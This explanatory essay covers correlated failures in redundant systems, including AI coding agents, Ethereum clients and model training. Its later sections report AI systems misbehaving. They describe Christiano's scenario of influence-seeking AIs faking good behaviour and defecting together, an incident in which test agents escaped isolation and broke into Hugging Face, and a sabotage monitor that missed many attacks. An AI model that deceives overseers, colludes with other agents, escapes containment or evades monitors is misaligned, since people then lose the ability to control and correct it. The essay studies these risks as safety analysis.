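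Designers rarely know a(x) and b(x) in advance, so the result shows what is possible but can't be used to predict how much a given project would gain. Littlewood and Miller found the best way to divide methods among versions for certain systems that need only one version to work. For a two-out-of-three vote, they could not find a simple rule without making assumptions that nobody could check in practice.

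### The same experiment with AI coding agents

Cost has always been the main practical objection to N-version programming, since writing N versions costs roughly N times as much as writing one. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software engineering blog Shape of Code, notes that people are trying the idea again because language models have made programs much cheaper to write.

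In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to AI coding agents, which write and test programs largely by themselves. They used five agent systems and 23 models, and had each model write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 entry tests.

Individually, these programs were somewhat better than the students'. Over a million tests, 27 of the 48 never failed. But two or more failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Using different languages did not stop programs from failing together. More than half of the pairs of faulty programs in different languages failed on exactly the same tests.

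Most of the joint failures came from one mistake in geometry. The program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that covers them. Many agents instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger when the points lie almost in a line. For example, if two points are 2 km apart and the third is 100 m to the side of their midpoint, a circle with a radius of 1 km covers all three, but the circle through them has a radius of about 5 km.

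Ron and colleagues attribute the joint failures largely to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Ambiguity explains a smaller group of failures, in which the specification left open how to measure an angle and the two possible readings gave different answers in very close cases. But the circle mistake looks more like an ordinary geometry error that a clearer specification might not have prevented.

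#### What the vote removed

Ron and colleagues then formed every possible group of three from the 48 programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for one program to 131 for a majority vote among three, and 68% of the groups never failed. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have averaged about 0.3 failures each.

Much of the improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times and accounted for over half of all failures. Without it, the average for a single program would have been 173 failures, and voting would have reduced that to only about 136.

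Voting only slightly reduced failures from the circle mistake. The published counts imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 tests. A group of three fails on those tests if at least two of its members are among the 18, which is true of 31% of the groups, compared with 38% of single programs that fail.

A larger vote would have done better, and a vote among all 48 programs would always have been right, because the 18 that made the mistake were a minority. But if 30 of the 48 had made the mistake, voting would have made the result worse. An engineer without the right answers to compare with cannot tell which situation applies.

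#### Twelve models on 224 problems

One specification is a narrow basis for general conclusions. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used 224 programming-contest problems. Twelve models wrote programs for each problem in five languages and with three styles of instruction, one of which asked for an unconventional solution. The researchers discarded programs that failed a few basic tests, then simulated votes among the rest.

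On average, a single program was completely correct 88% of the time. A vote among three was correct 90% of the time, and a vote among five 91%. To judge how much of the possible benefit this represents, Nogueira and colleagues divided the improvement by the improvement that independent failures would have produced:

| Programs in the vote | Share of the possible gain, three programs | Share of the possible gain, five programs |
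|---|---|---|
| Any mixture | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| All in one language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| All from one style of instruction | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| All from one model | 0.27 | 0.24 |

The choice of model mattered most. The style of instruction made little difference to how the programs were written or which tests they failed, even when it asked for something unconventional. The best pairing, an open model from OpenAI and one from Google, achieved 0.59 of the possible gain with three programs and 0.69 with five. These figures probably understate how independently the models reasoned, because the baseline treats all tests of the same kind as equally hard.

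Even programs that failed different tests often had the same underlying fault. On one problem, 34 faulty programs showed 16 different patterns of failed tests, but most of them relied on overall totals, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how its contents were arranged. A buyer who compared only the lists of failed tests could have concluded that the programs were quite diverse.

No combination of models beat the best single model, which was right 98% of the time. The best pair reached 97%. The study did not include the strongest models available, so a mixture of those might do better. But the results suggest that a hospital choosing between one excellent X-ray model and a vote among several ordinary ones should test the excellent model alone first.

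### Ethereum's separate programs

Contest problems and student projects are small, and their failures harm nobody. Ethereum, one of the largest blockchain networks, has used separately written programs for years to handle a great deal of money. Thousands of computers around the world keep copies of a shared record of transactions, which grows by one block at a time. Participants called validators put down a deposit, or stake, and vote on new blocks, with each vote weighted by the size of the stake. A block becomes final once validators with two-thirds of the total stake have backed it through two rounds of voting, after which reversing it is practically impossible.

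Each computer that votes in Ethereum runs two programs, an execution client that processes transactions and a consensus client that handles votes. Separate teams have written several clients of each kind to a common specification. This resembles N-version programming, except that most computers run only one client of each kind and the vote takes place between computers.

The effect of a fault in one Ethereum client depends heavily on how much of the stake relies on that client. *Diversity*, a chapter of the online guide eth2book, describes the possible outcomes.

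| Share of the stake using the faulty client | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Less than one-third | The network keeps making blocks final |
| More than one-third | If the client stops, no block becomes final |
| About half | If the client accepts invalid blocks, the record can split permanently in two within three to four weeks |
| About two-thirds or more | The network can make an invalid record final, possibly within 13 minutes |

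Ethereum can recover when too many validators are missing. After about half an hour without a final block, the missing validators lose their deposits at an increasing rate until the remaining validators hold two-thirds of the stake and can make blocks final again.

#### December 2025: one client fails

On 4 December 2025, nearly all the computers running Prysm, a consensus client, became overloaded. Offchain Labs, which develops Prysm, explains in *Mainnet postmortems* that the software rebuilt an old state of the record to check each vote from a computer that had fallen out of step with the network. Some machines attempted the same rebuild more than 700 times at once. The faulty code had run on test networks for a month, but nothing there had triggered it.

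Participation, the share of the stake whose votes arrived, fell to 75%. Blocks continued to become final because participation stayed above two-thirds, but 18.5% of blocks were missing. Operators solved the problem by switching on an existing Prysm setting, and participation was above 95% again about four and a half hours after the trouble began. Ordinary users hardly noticed. If more than a third of the stake had relied on Prysm, the same fault would have stopped blocks from becoming final.

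#### May 2023: more than one client fails

A similar overload had much worse effects on 11 and 12 May 2023, because it also hit Teku, another consensus client. Prysm had only about 33% of the stake at the time, but participation fell to 30.7%. Blocks stopped becoming final for about 25 minutes on the first day and about an hour on the second. The network recovered both times without intervention, partly because Lighthouse, a third consensus client, kept working.

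Lighthouse survived because its developers had designed it to discard votes for old blocks, whereas Prysm kept checking them so that it could choose correctly if the network ever split into competing records. Offchain Labs acknowledges that Lighthouse's approach was better on those two days, but points out that it would have made matters worse in a badly split network. Littlewood and Miller had this kind of difference in mind, where each method has trouble in conditions that suit the other.

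The variety of clients also helped trigger the incident. Some clients, including Lighthouse, normally send votes for old blocks when their execution client stops responding. Those votes were valid and did not harm Lighthouse, but large numbers of them overwhelmed Prysm. Testing each client on its own could have missed this problem.

#### February 2025: three clients lack the same setting

Developers try out each upgrade on test networks, where the coins have no value. On 24 February 2025 they activated the Pectra upgrade on one of these, Holesky. Within hours, three of the five execution clients (Geth, Nethermind and Besu) accepted an invalid block, while Erigon and Reth rejected it.

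According to Galaxy's *Ethereum All Core Developers Execution Call #206 Writeup*, three of the five teams had not set the correct Holesky address for the contract through which new validators pay their deposits. That address is different on every Ethereum network. The three teams had written their programs separately but made the same omission, like the students who forgot the same angle.

Most of the network used one of those three clients, so most of the stake backed the invalid record. ChainSafe's *Lodestar Holesky Rescue Retrospective* describes how close that record came to being final. ChainSafe develops the consensus client Lodestar, and its validators held about 6% of Holesky's stake. While an unrelated bug kept them offline, the invalid record had 65% of the vote. ChainSafe fixed the bug and restarted its validators, but all of them used Geth, so they voted for the invalid record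 too. Its share reached 71%, enough to pass the first of the two rounds. ChainSafe and the Lighthouse team then switched off their validators to keep it from passing the second.

Recovery was slow. Few computers had the valid record, so clients following it had trouble finding others to copy it from. Validators that had voted for the invalid record risked losing their deposits if they changed sides. Seri-Levi reports in *The Pectra Holesky Incident* that Lighthouse also could not delete old data while no blocks were becoming final, so its storage on each computer grew from about 20 gigabytes to more than a terabyte.

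According to Blockworks' *Holesky hiccup tests Ethereum's resilience*, developers concluded that this particular mistake could not have happened on the main network. But nine days later the same upgrade ran into a different configuration problem on Sepolia, another test network. *Sepolia Pectra Incident Update* (Beiko, 2025) explains that an unusual feature of Sepolia's deposit contract kept many execution clients from including transactions in blocks. Engineers identified the cause within minutes, but restoring normal service took about six and a half hours.

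### What has to differ

All the versions in a vote have to give the same answer when they work correctly, so they cannot differ in everything. They need the same requirements, and on Holesky they all needed the same deposit address. The teams can differ in how they arrive at these and check them.

A mistake in a shared specification can mislead every team that reads it. Knight and Leveson describe a project in which engineers independently wrote two specifications in a formal language and compared them mathematically before programming began. In another project, one person wrote all three specifications, each in a different language, so any misunderstanding could have appeared in all three. Ethereum's developers removed a misleading sentence from their common specification after fixing a fault in Nethermind's handling of a cryptographic check, according to *BLS12-381 Pairing Consensus Issue*,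 a post on an Ethereum forum.

Configuration settings deserve the same independent checking as program code. If the five Ethereum teams had each confirmed the deposit address by processing a real Holesky deposit before the upgrade, at least one of the three with the wrong address would probably have noticed the error and warned the others. Copying the address from another team's program would have been quicker but removed the independent check.

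Different programmers using different languages often still choose the same algorithm. To avoid the mistake of confusing the two circles, a manager could have told one team to solve the problem with a formula and another to search numerically for the best centre. The search might introduce rounding errors, but it could not introduce that mistake.

A model learns its method from examples, so a gap in the examples has much the same effect as a gap in a specification. Two models trained on the same collection of X-rays share any gap in it, even if they were trained with different code.

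### What different versions cost

AI has reduced the cost of writing a second program more than the cost of maintaining it. Each version needs its own updates, tests and security fixes for as long as it runs. The Teku team alone receives about 100 reports of possible vulnerabilities in a typical year, and the number has risen sharply as AI systems have got better at finding flaws, according to EconoTimes' *Consensys Plans Post-Quantum and AI Defense Push for Ethereum Clients*. Knight and Leveson expected most projects to save money by duplicating only their most critical functions. A hospital could similarly buy a second model just for collapsed lungs and use a single model for everything less urgent.

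Even when good alternatives exist, most users may choose the same one. In January 2022, the Prysm client had about 68% of Ethereum's validators, more than the two-thirds at which one faulty client can make an invalid record final. Its share later fell, but after the failure of December 2025, another client, Lighthouse, may have had more than 56%. Each operator has good reason to choose the client that has worked best so far, but if most do, the network becomes less diverse.

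After Holesky, ChainSafe planned to split its validators equally among all five execution clients. If the whole network had done this, the three faulty clients would have had 60% of the stake instead of about 71%. Neither the invalid record nor the valid one, with 40%, could have passed even the first round immediately. Developers would have had more time to respond, but the network would still have stopped finalizing blocks.

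### Training models to make different mistakes

Developers could also try to train AI models so that they make different mistakes. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, ask whether several models trained on one dataset can be as unlikely to fail together as models trained on separate datasets. Their paper is mathematical and reports no experiments. It deals with models that answer yes or no and measures the chance that all of them are wrong about the same person or image.

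The answer depends on why a model gets an input wrong. The training data may lack the examples the model needed, or the random numbers used in training may have led to a bad solution. Those numbers typically set the model's starting weights and the order of the training examples.

#### When the data are missing

No training method can make up for examples missing from every model's training data. Suppose one image in 1,000 comes from the third make of X-ray machine, the one that exposes the blind spot in the hospitals' model. If ten models all learn from the same 1,000 images, there is a 37% chance that none of those images comes from that make, in which case all ten may misread its images. The chance would be the same with a hundred models, but it falls to 0.7% with 5,000 shared images and to less than 0.005% with 10,000.

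Cohen and colleagues prove that this cost is unavoidable in some cases. If developers want the chance that all the models fail on such an input to be at most γ, they may need to multiply their data by an amount proportional to log(1/γ). Lowering that chance from one in 100 to one in 10,000 would then take about twice as much data, however many models they train. Cohen and colleagues conclude that running several models gives false security on such inputs unless the models are trained on independent data.

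#### When chance in training is the cause

Training again with new random numbers can help if those numbers, more than the data, determine whether a model makes a given mistake. Cohen and colleagues express this condition using replicability. A training method is ρ-replicable for a given input if two models trained with the same random numbers on separate samples of data give the same answer to that input with probability at least 1 − ρ.

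Let q be the chance that one model is wrong about an input, and suppose q is less than one-half. If a developer trains k models on the same data, each with new random numbers, then for at least a fraction 1 − √ρ of possible data sets:

chance that all k models are wrong ≤ (2q + √ρ)ᵏ

If q is 5% and ρ is 0.0001, the bound for three models is 0.11³, or about 0.13%, and it holds for at least 99% of data sets. Three models trained on separate data would all be wrong only 0.0125% of the time.

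The method is designed to give consistent answers across data sets, but models built with different random numbers err differently. If changing the data hardly affects the answer, the random numbers must determine it, so each new set of random numbers gives the next model another chance to be right.

This guarantee requires a lot of data, and the amount grows at least roughly in proportion to 1/ρ². Cohen and colleagues say that giving each model its own data is usually more efficient, unless the developer needs replicability for another reason. Ordinary training also may not meet the condition. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges that differed only in their random numbers, and the judges' errors were still clearly correlated.

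#### Dividing the data

A developer with a fixed amount of data can train one model on all of it or several models on parts of it. Cohen and colleagues apply an earlier result to the case of two models. If each half of the data has n examples and d measures how flexible the model is, then in the worst case the error of one model trained on everything shrinks in proportion to (d/n) × log(n/d). The chance that two models trained on separate halves are both wrong shrinks in proportion to d/n. When n is 1,000 times d, the logarithm is about seven, so a joint failure of the two models could be several times rarer than an error by the single model, depending on the constants involved.

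Each of the two models may be less accurate than the single model would have been. That trade-off makes sense for a hospital that sends an image to a radiologist if either model flags it, but not for a hospital that uses one model at a time. The result also assumes that all the training labels are correct and that a perfect model is possible, neither of which is likely for X-rays.

#### Starting from the same pretrained model

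Few hospitals would train a model from scratch; most would more likely adapt a large pretrained one. The base model can then cause shared mistakes, even if each hospital adapts it with its own data. Cohen and colleagues show this using Eckhardt and Lee's mathematics for difficult inputs, with the base model in place of the input. A base that is weak on an image makes every model adapted from it more likely to fail on that image, so models with a shared base fail together at least as often as models with separate bases, and usually more often.

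Suppose one base model in ten has a weakness that makes adapted versions misread a certain image half the time, and the other nine don't. An adapted model then has a 5% chance of misreading the image. Three models built on three separately chosen bases would all misread it 0.0125% of the time, while three built on one shared base would all misread it 1.25% of the time, a hundred times as often.

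## When many systems must fail and when one is enough

The case for distribution applies to catastrophes that require many systems to fail together. Losing a service is one example, because one working system may be enough to keep the service going. But when a single system can carry out a harmful act, every extra system is another chance for the act to happen.

### Loss of service and harmful action

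Suppose the ten hospitals also use their AI system to send patient records to other clinics. If nine copies crash, the tenth can still read the most urgent X-rays for the whole network. But if one copy publishes every patient's records, the other nine cannot make them private again. Missed collapsed lungs fall between these cases. Each faulty copy harms patients at its own hospital, so the total harm is roughly proportional to the number of faulty copies.

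Protection against one danger can increase the other. *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, a blog post, quotes the political scientist Scott Sagan on Americans' demand that their nuclear weapons always work, even after a devastating attack, and never go off by accident or without permission. Keeping more weapons at more sites helps meet the first demand, since some will survive an attack, but each added weapon could also go off by mistake.

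### One hundred systems

If 100 systems each have a 0.1% chance of failing in a given year, an average of 0.1 of them fail per year, regardless of how their failures are related. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one system fails is 9.5%, and the chance that all of them fail is practically zero. If the failures are perfectly correlated, either all 100 systems fail or none does, so both chances are 0.1%.

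| Failures needed for a catastrophe | Chance if independent | Chance if perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| At least 2 | 0.46% | 0.1% |
| At least 3 | 0.015% | 0.1% |
| All 100 | Practically zero | 0.1% |

With these numbers, independence is worse if one or two failures are enough and better if it takes three or more.

The same reversal appears in the average damage per year. The figures below count the damage from a single failure as 1.

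| How damage grows | Independent | Perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|
| The first failure does all the damage | 0.095 | 0.001 |
| In proportion to the number of failures | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| With the square of the number of failures | 0.11 | 10 |

In the last row, the correlated systems rarely fail, but when they do, the damage is 100², or 10,000. Independent systems nearly always fail one at a time, causing damage of 1 each time. Damage might grow this way if each failure also makes the others harder to repair. Beale, Rand and colleagues studied the same problem in banking in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (2011). A bank that spreads its investments lowers its own risk of failure, but if many banks spread theirs in the same way, more of them are likely to fail together.

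Partial correlation can leave an operator exposed both to a single failure and to all systems failing together. If a tenth of each system's failures come from a cause that takes down all 100, the chance of at least one failure is still 8.6%. The chance that all fail is 0.01%, and the average squared damage is 1.1, ten times the figure for independent systems.

### Christiano's correlated automation failure

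The best-known account of an AI catastrophe in which many systems fail together comes from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, describes it roughly as follows:

1. Companies, governments and armies hand more and more work to AI systems. Training keeps whatever performs well.
2. Some of these systems come to seek influence for its own sake. They behave well because that is the best way to gain more of it, so tests of good behaviour do not weed them out.
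3. Now and then one system fails badly. An automated company might run off with its customers' money, for example. People deal with these cases, perhaps so well that no failure is ever large enough to prompt a general response.
4. Eventually people depend on the systems so heavily that they could not recover if many failed at once. The influence-seeking systems then have less reason to keep cooperating.
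5. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack makes a few systems go wrong. The disruption pushes others into conditions they were not trained for, and they fail too.

This combines a common cause with propagation. The common cause is a motive, so the systems don't need to share weights or even a bug. The timing isn't random either, because every influence-seeking system has the same reason to wait until people cannot recover. Running the systems at different sites or under different owners would not remove that reason, and Christiano thinks a messy, distributed world gives such systems more opportunities.

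Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected in the comments on *What failure looks like* that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would police each other. He added that the world might not recover if every national leader launched a coup on the same day, but that this doesn't make such coups likely. Wei Dai replied that a catastrophe could become the faster or surer way to gain influence, especially if the systems expected people to take their influence back. Dai's precedent was China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power without much coordination.

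Ngo thought the answer depended on how powerful each system was. If each had about as much power as a company, a group of them would struggle to cause a catastrophe if the rest opposed them, but if each had as much power as a country, the group could do so fairly easily. Ngo later reread the post, found it too vague about which failures would be irrecoverable and how closely the systems would have to cooperate, and became less confident in the scenario. Christiano had also written in the discussion that people would probably avoid catastrophe.

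Ngo's complaint about vagueness is fair. The post gives no way to estimate the probability that ten companies' accounting systems stop or that ten armies' systems ignore orders, which are very different failures. But the point about dependence holds even if the systems don't seek influence. People who have forgotten how to do a job cannot take it back quickly, whatever made the machines stop. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano imagined people delegating work to 100 billion AI "employees" and argued that people would eventually be unable to reverse this, because almost everyone doing the work would oppose the reversal.

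The other half of Christiano's post describes a catastrophe in which each system pursues a target that is easy to measure, such as a fall in reported crime, and people gradually lose the ability to steer society towards what they really want. Backup systems offer no protection against this, because no system fails in the ordinary sense and each does what its training rewarded.

### Whether similar systems will be aligned together

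AI safety researchers call a system aligned if it tries to do what people intend, and misaligned if it pursues something else. Since 2020 they have debated an argument that advanced AI systems will be nearly all aligned or nearly all misaligned:

1. Training a leading model takes far more computing power than running it. Its developer can therefore run many copies, and will adapt them to new tasks instead of training new models.
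2. Most other organisations will buy or license the model. Those that build their own will imitate the method that worked, because a failed training run is very expensive.
3. Developers will use each model to help build the next, which will probably have similar goals.
4. By the time less careful developers can match the first advanced model, the leading models will be well ahead of it.

If this is right, nobody can rely on a well-behaved majority to restrain a few misaligned systems, because the two will not coexist. Misaligned systems with the same goals could also cooperate easily and wait for the best moment to act, so people might get no warning.

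The danger of such similarity depends on how many misaligned systems it takes to cause a catastrophe. Suppose there are ten leading models, each with a 10% chance of being misaligned. If the chances are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one is misaligned, but only a one in ten billion chance that all are. If the models are either all aligned or all misaligned, both chances are 10%. Similarity is therefore safer if one misaligned model is enough to cause a catastrophe, and much more dangerous if it takes all ten.

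Critics of the argument ask in what respect the systems will be similar. Two systems may use the same algorithms but receive very different training for their final tasks, and that training may affect whether they are aligned. The argument's defenders reply that such training mostly teaches a general model which of its abilities to use and doesn't change its goals. Critics also point out that people are built alike and still fight each other. Even identical systems could come into conflict if each sought resources for itself.

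The claim that there will be no warning seems weaker than the rest, because a misaligned system might try to deceive people before it was good at it, or researchers might expose one in a test. An incident in July 2026 was a related kind of warning. OpenAI reports that during internal cybersecurity tests, AI agents that should have been isolated from the internet unexpectedly began communicating with each other, escaped that isolation, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. An unreleased research model was responsible for much of the activity.

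The agents cooperated without anyone having planned it, as the argument would predict, but they did not wait until nobody could stop them. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, and it describes the agents' actions as a by-product of trying to solve the test. The incident is therefore good evidence that agents can work together in ways their developer did not intend, but much weaker evidence that they would hide a common goal for years.

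### The unilateralist's curse

Independent decision-makers can cause harm even when all of them mean well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any one member can take an action that affects everyone. Each member estimates the action's value and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The most optimistic member therefore decides for the whole group, and a larger group is more likely to include someone who is far too optimistic. The winner of an auction often pays too much for the same reason.

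In their model, the action has a true value V, and each of N agents estimates V plus a random error. F(d) is the probability that the error is no larger than d. If V is negative, the chance that at least one agent goes ahead anyway is:

chance of a harmful action = 1 − F(−V)ᴺ

Suppose several AI developers are each deciding whether to publish a powerful model's weights, and publication would do more harm than good. The table assumes a true value of −1 and independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1.

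| Developers who could publish | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

If all the developers made the same error, the chance would be 16% in every row. So correlated errors, which make backup models less useful, also protect against the curse. Real developers read much of the same research and run similar tests, so their errors are probably neither independent nor identical.

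Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should be less willing to act alone, for example by requiring a higher estimated value before acting. They calculate that the best threshold for four agents is 1 instead of zero, if the values of possible actions average zero and vary as much as the errors do. In the publication example, that threshold cuts the chance of a harmful release from 50% to 9%. A release with a true value of +1 would still happen 94% of the time, because only one of the four has to estimate its value above the threshold.

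The group could also agree to wait, as American microbiologists did in 1974 when they agreed to a moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which joins DNA from different organisms. The moratorium held until a conference the next year produced guidelines. The developers could instead hold a majority vote, but this would leave out most of the people the release would affect, and one developer could ignore the result.

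One objection is that people who acted alone have often done good. Bostrom and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most people with the same access presumably thought this would be wrong. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasises Bostrom and colleagues' admission that the historical record does not clearly favour conformity. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that the curse may have done good in the past by offsetting too much deference to authority. It therefore remains unclear whether people should defer to others in ordinary decisions. Past benefits are less reassuring about a release that nobody can undo, because they came from acts that people could survive or correct.

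The curse also applies in reverse when any one member can block an action, as each permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can. If each of the ten hospitals could veto a safety update for the whole network, one overcautious IT department could leave all ten with a known fault.

### More places to steal from and more people to trust

A thief needs only one copy of a model's weights, so every site that holds a complete copy adds to the risk of theft. If each site has a 1% chance per year of having its weights stolen, independently of the others, the chance of a theft somewhere is about 3% with three sites, 10% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Beyond the first few sites, extra ones hardly reduce the chance that all go down together, but the risk of theft keeps growing. A limited security budget makes this worse because the operator has to spread it over more sites.

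Adding guards has a similar drawback. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004) argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that this could make the sites less secure, because a guard might be an insider who helps the attackers. If one guard in 1,000 would help attackers, a force of 100 has a 9.5% chance of including at least one, the same as the chance of at least one failure among the 100 systems.

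*With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) lists common-mode problems as one of Sagan's three reasons. The others are social shirking, in which people relax because they expect someone else to do the job, and overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they feel safer. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated adding guards to a security system, and the results supported two of the three hypotheses, including the one about common-mode error. A simulation can show that this mechanism is possible, but not how often it occurs among real guards.

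Spare weapons kept at separate sites may survive an attack on the main depots, but those sites also need their own trustworthy guards. Arms Control Wonk (2009), a blog, warned of this problem after a magazine article suggested that year that Pakistan might keep nuclear weapons or components outside its normal depots.

Using separate operators for AI systems can multiply the number of people with access, even if the number of sites stays the same. Ten hospitals that each employ their own administrators have to trust ten teams. A central team could be smaller and better vetted, but one dishonest member could then reach every server.

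### Stopping or correcting every copy

The features that make a system hard to lose also make it hard to stop. If an operator can shut down each of 100 copies with 99% reliability, and the attempts are independent, the chance of stopping them all is only 37%. Stopping 99 of the 100 is a good result for a faulty X-ray model, but it may be worthless against a system that can copy itself, because the remaining copy can replace the other 99.

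Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that powerful AI systems run across many computers and have no single off switch, so companies try to cut off what the systems need. A product from MuleSoft, which Salesforce owns, can halt a single request, an agent or a whole company's account, and then blocks the agent's passwords and other credentials. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began requiring staff to pause a suspicious agent unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

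These measures work only if the operator controls the machines. If a rogue AI has spread to computers around the world, the remaining options are drastic. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper from the think tank RAND, examines three: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools to counter the rogue system. The first two would also disable much of what people were trying to protect, including hospitals that depend on the same networks.

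Another proposal is to build the off switch into the hardware. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, suggested in 2024 that advanced AI chips should run only with authorisation, which an authority could withhold. For this to work everywhere, every country with access to such chips would have to cooperate. It would also create a shared cause of failure. If all ten hospitals' chips needed permission from one authority, an expired certificate or a hack at that authority could stop all ten servers at once. Several authorities with separate systems would reduce that danger, but then a rogue system could keep running wherever one authority failed to act.

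The same trade-off arises in a milder form when a fault needs correcting. OpenAI could quickly withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o, but a developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall them. An open letter supporting open weights, published by Microsoft (2026), concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse.

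### Keeping one operator from controlling everything

The same letter makes the strongest case for separate control, which is that organisations holding the weights can adapt a model to their needs and avoid being locked into one supplier. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* goes further and calls open weights the only way an AI can truly be its user's property. But it adds that publishing weights removes any chance of keeping criminals from using them. Some of Silicon Valley's biggest companies signed the letter. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, noted that Anthropic did not sign and published its own position three days later.

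Separate control mainly limits how much one person can do. Suppose each operator has a 1% chance of turning malicious in a given year. A single operator would then have a 1% chance of misusing or disabling every copy. With ten independent operators, the chance that at least one turns malicious is about 10%, but that operator controls only a tenth of the copies. Separate control would therefore help the ten hospitals if they feared that somebody might switch off all their servers, but it would hurt them if they feared a leak of the weights, because any one of the ten operators could leak them.

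This benefit applies as much to abuse of power as to accidents. An operator that runs every copy of a widely used AI system could change what the system tells people, or refuse to serve its opponents, and nobody would have an alternative. The more society depends on the system, the more this danger weighs against the convenience of correcting every copy at once.

Dispersing AI across more systems also leaves fewer people to oversee each one. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano suggested that AI systems would be easier to understand if there were fewer of them and more human labour went into each. A group of 100 experts could assign 50 people to each of two designs or five to each of 20. Using 20 designs protects better against a fault in one, but each design is less well understood.

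### Requiring several systems to agree

An operator can sometimes set up a system so that a harmful act requires several failures. Suppose five independent people or organisations hold keys to the hospital network's control plane, and a change needs approval from any three of them. Each keyholder has a 1% chance of being malicious and a 5% chance of being unreachable when needed.

| Arrangement | Chance that malicious holders can act | Chance that too few are reachable |
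|---|---|---|
| One key holder | 1% | 5% |
| Any one of five | 4.9% | 0.00003% |
| All five | 0.00000001% | 23% |
| Any three of five | 0.001% | 0.12% |

Requiring approval from three of five key holders makes both kinds of failure less likely than relying on a single key holder, so the always/never dilemma is not absolute. But the calculation assumes that the key holders are independent. If all five rely on copies of one AI model to judge whether a change is safe, one mistake by the model can mislead them all.

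The same condition applies to layers of protection around a single AI system, such as safety training combined with a monitor that watches for sabotage. Dung and Mai argue that such layers help only to the extent that they fail in different circumstances.

Axios reports that Anthropic ran an AI monitor ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks designed to test it. The monitor caught eight of them every time and missed 20 in all ten trials. It caught each of the other 12 at least once, so its average success rate was at least 23% per trial. If every attack had been equally hard to catch and the trials had been independent, the monitor should have missed no more than about three of the 40 in all ten trials. Running the same monitor again therefore did little to help with half of the attacks, and catching those would take a monitor that looks for something different.
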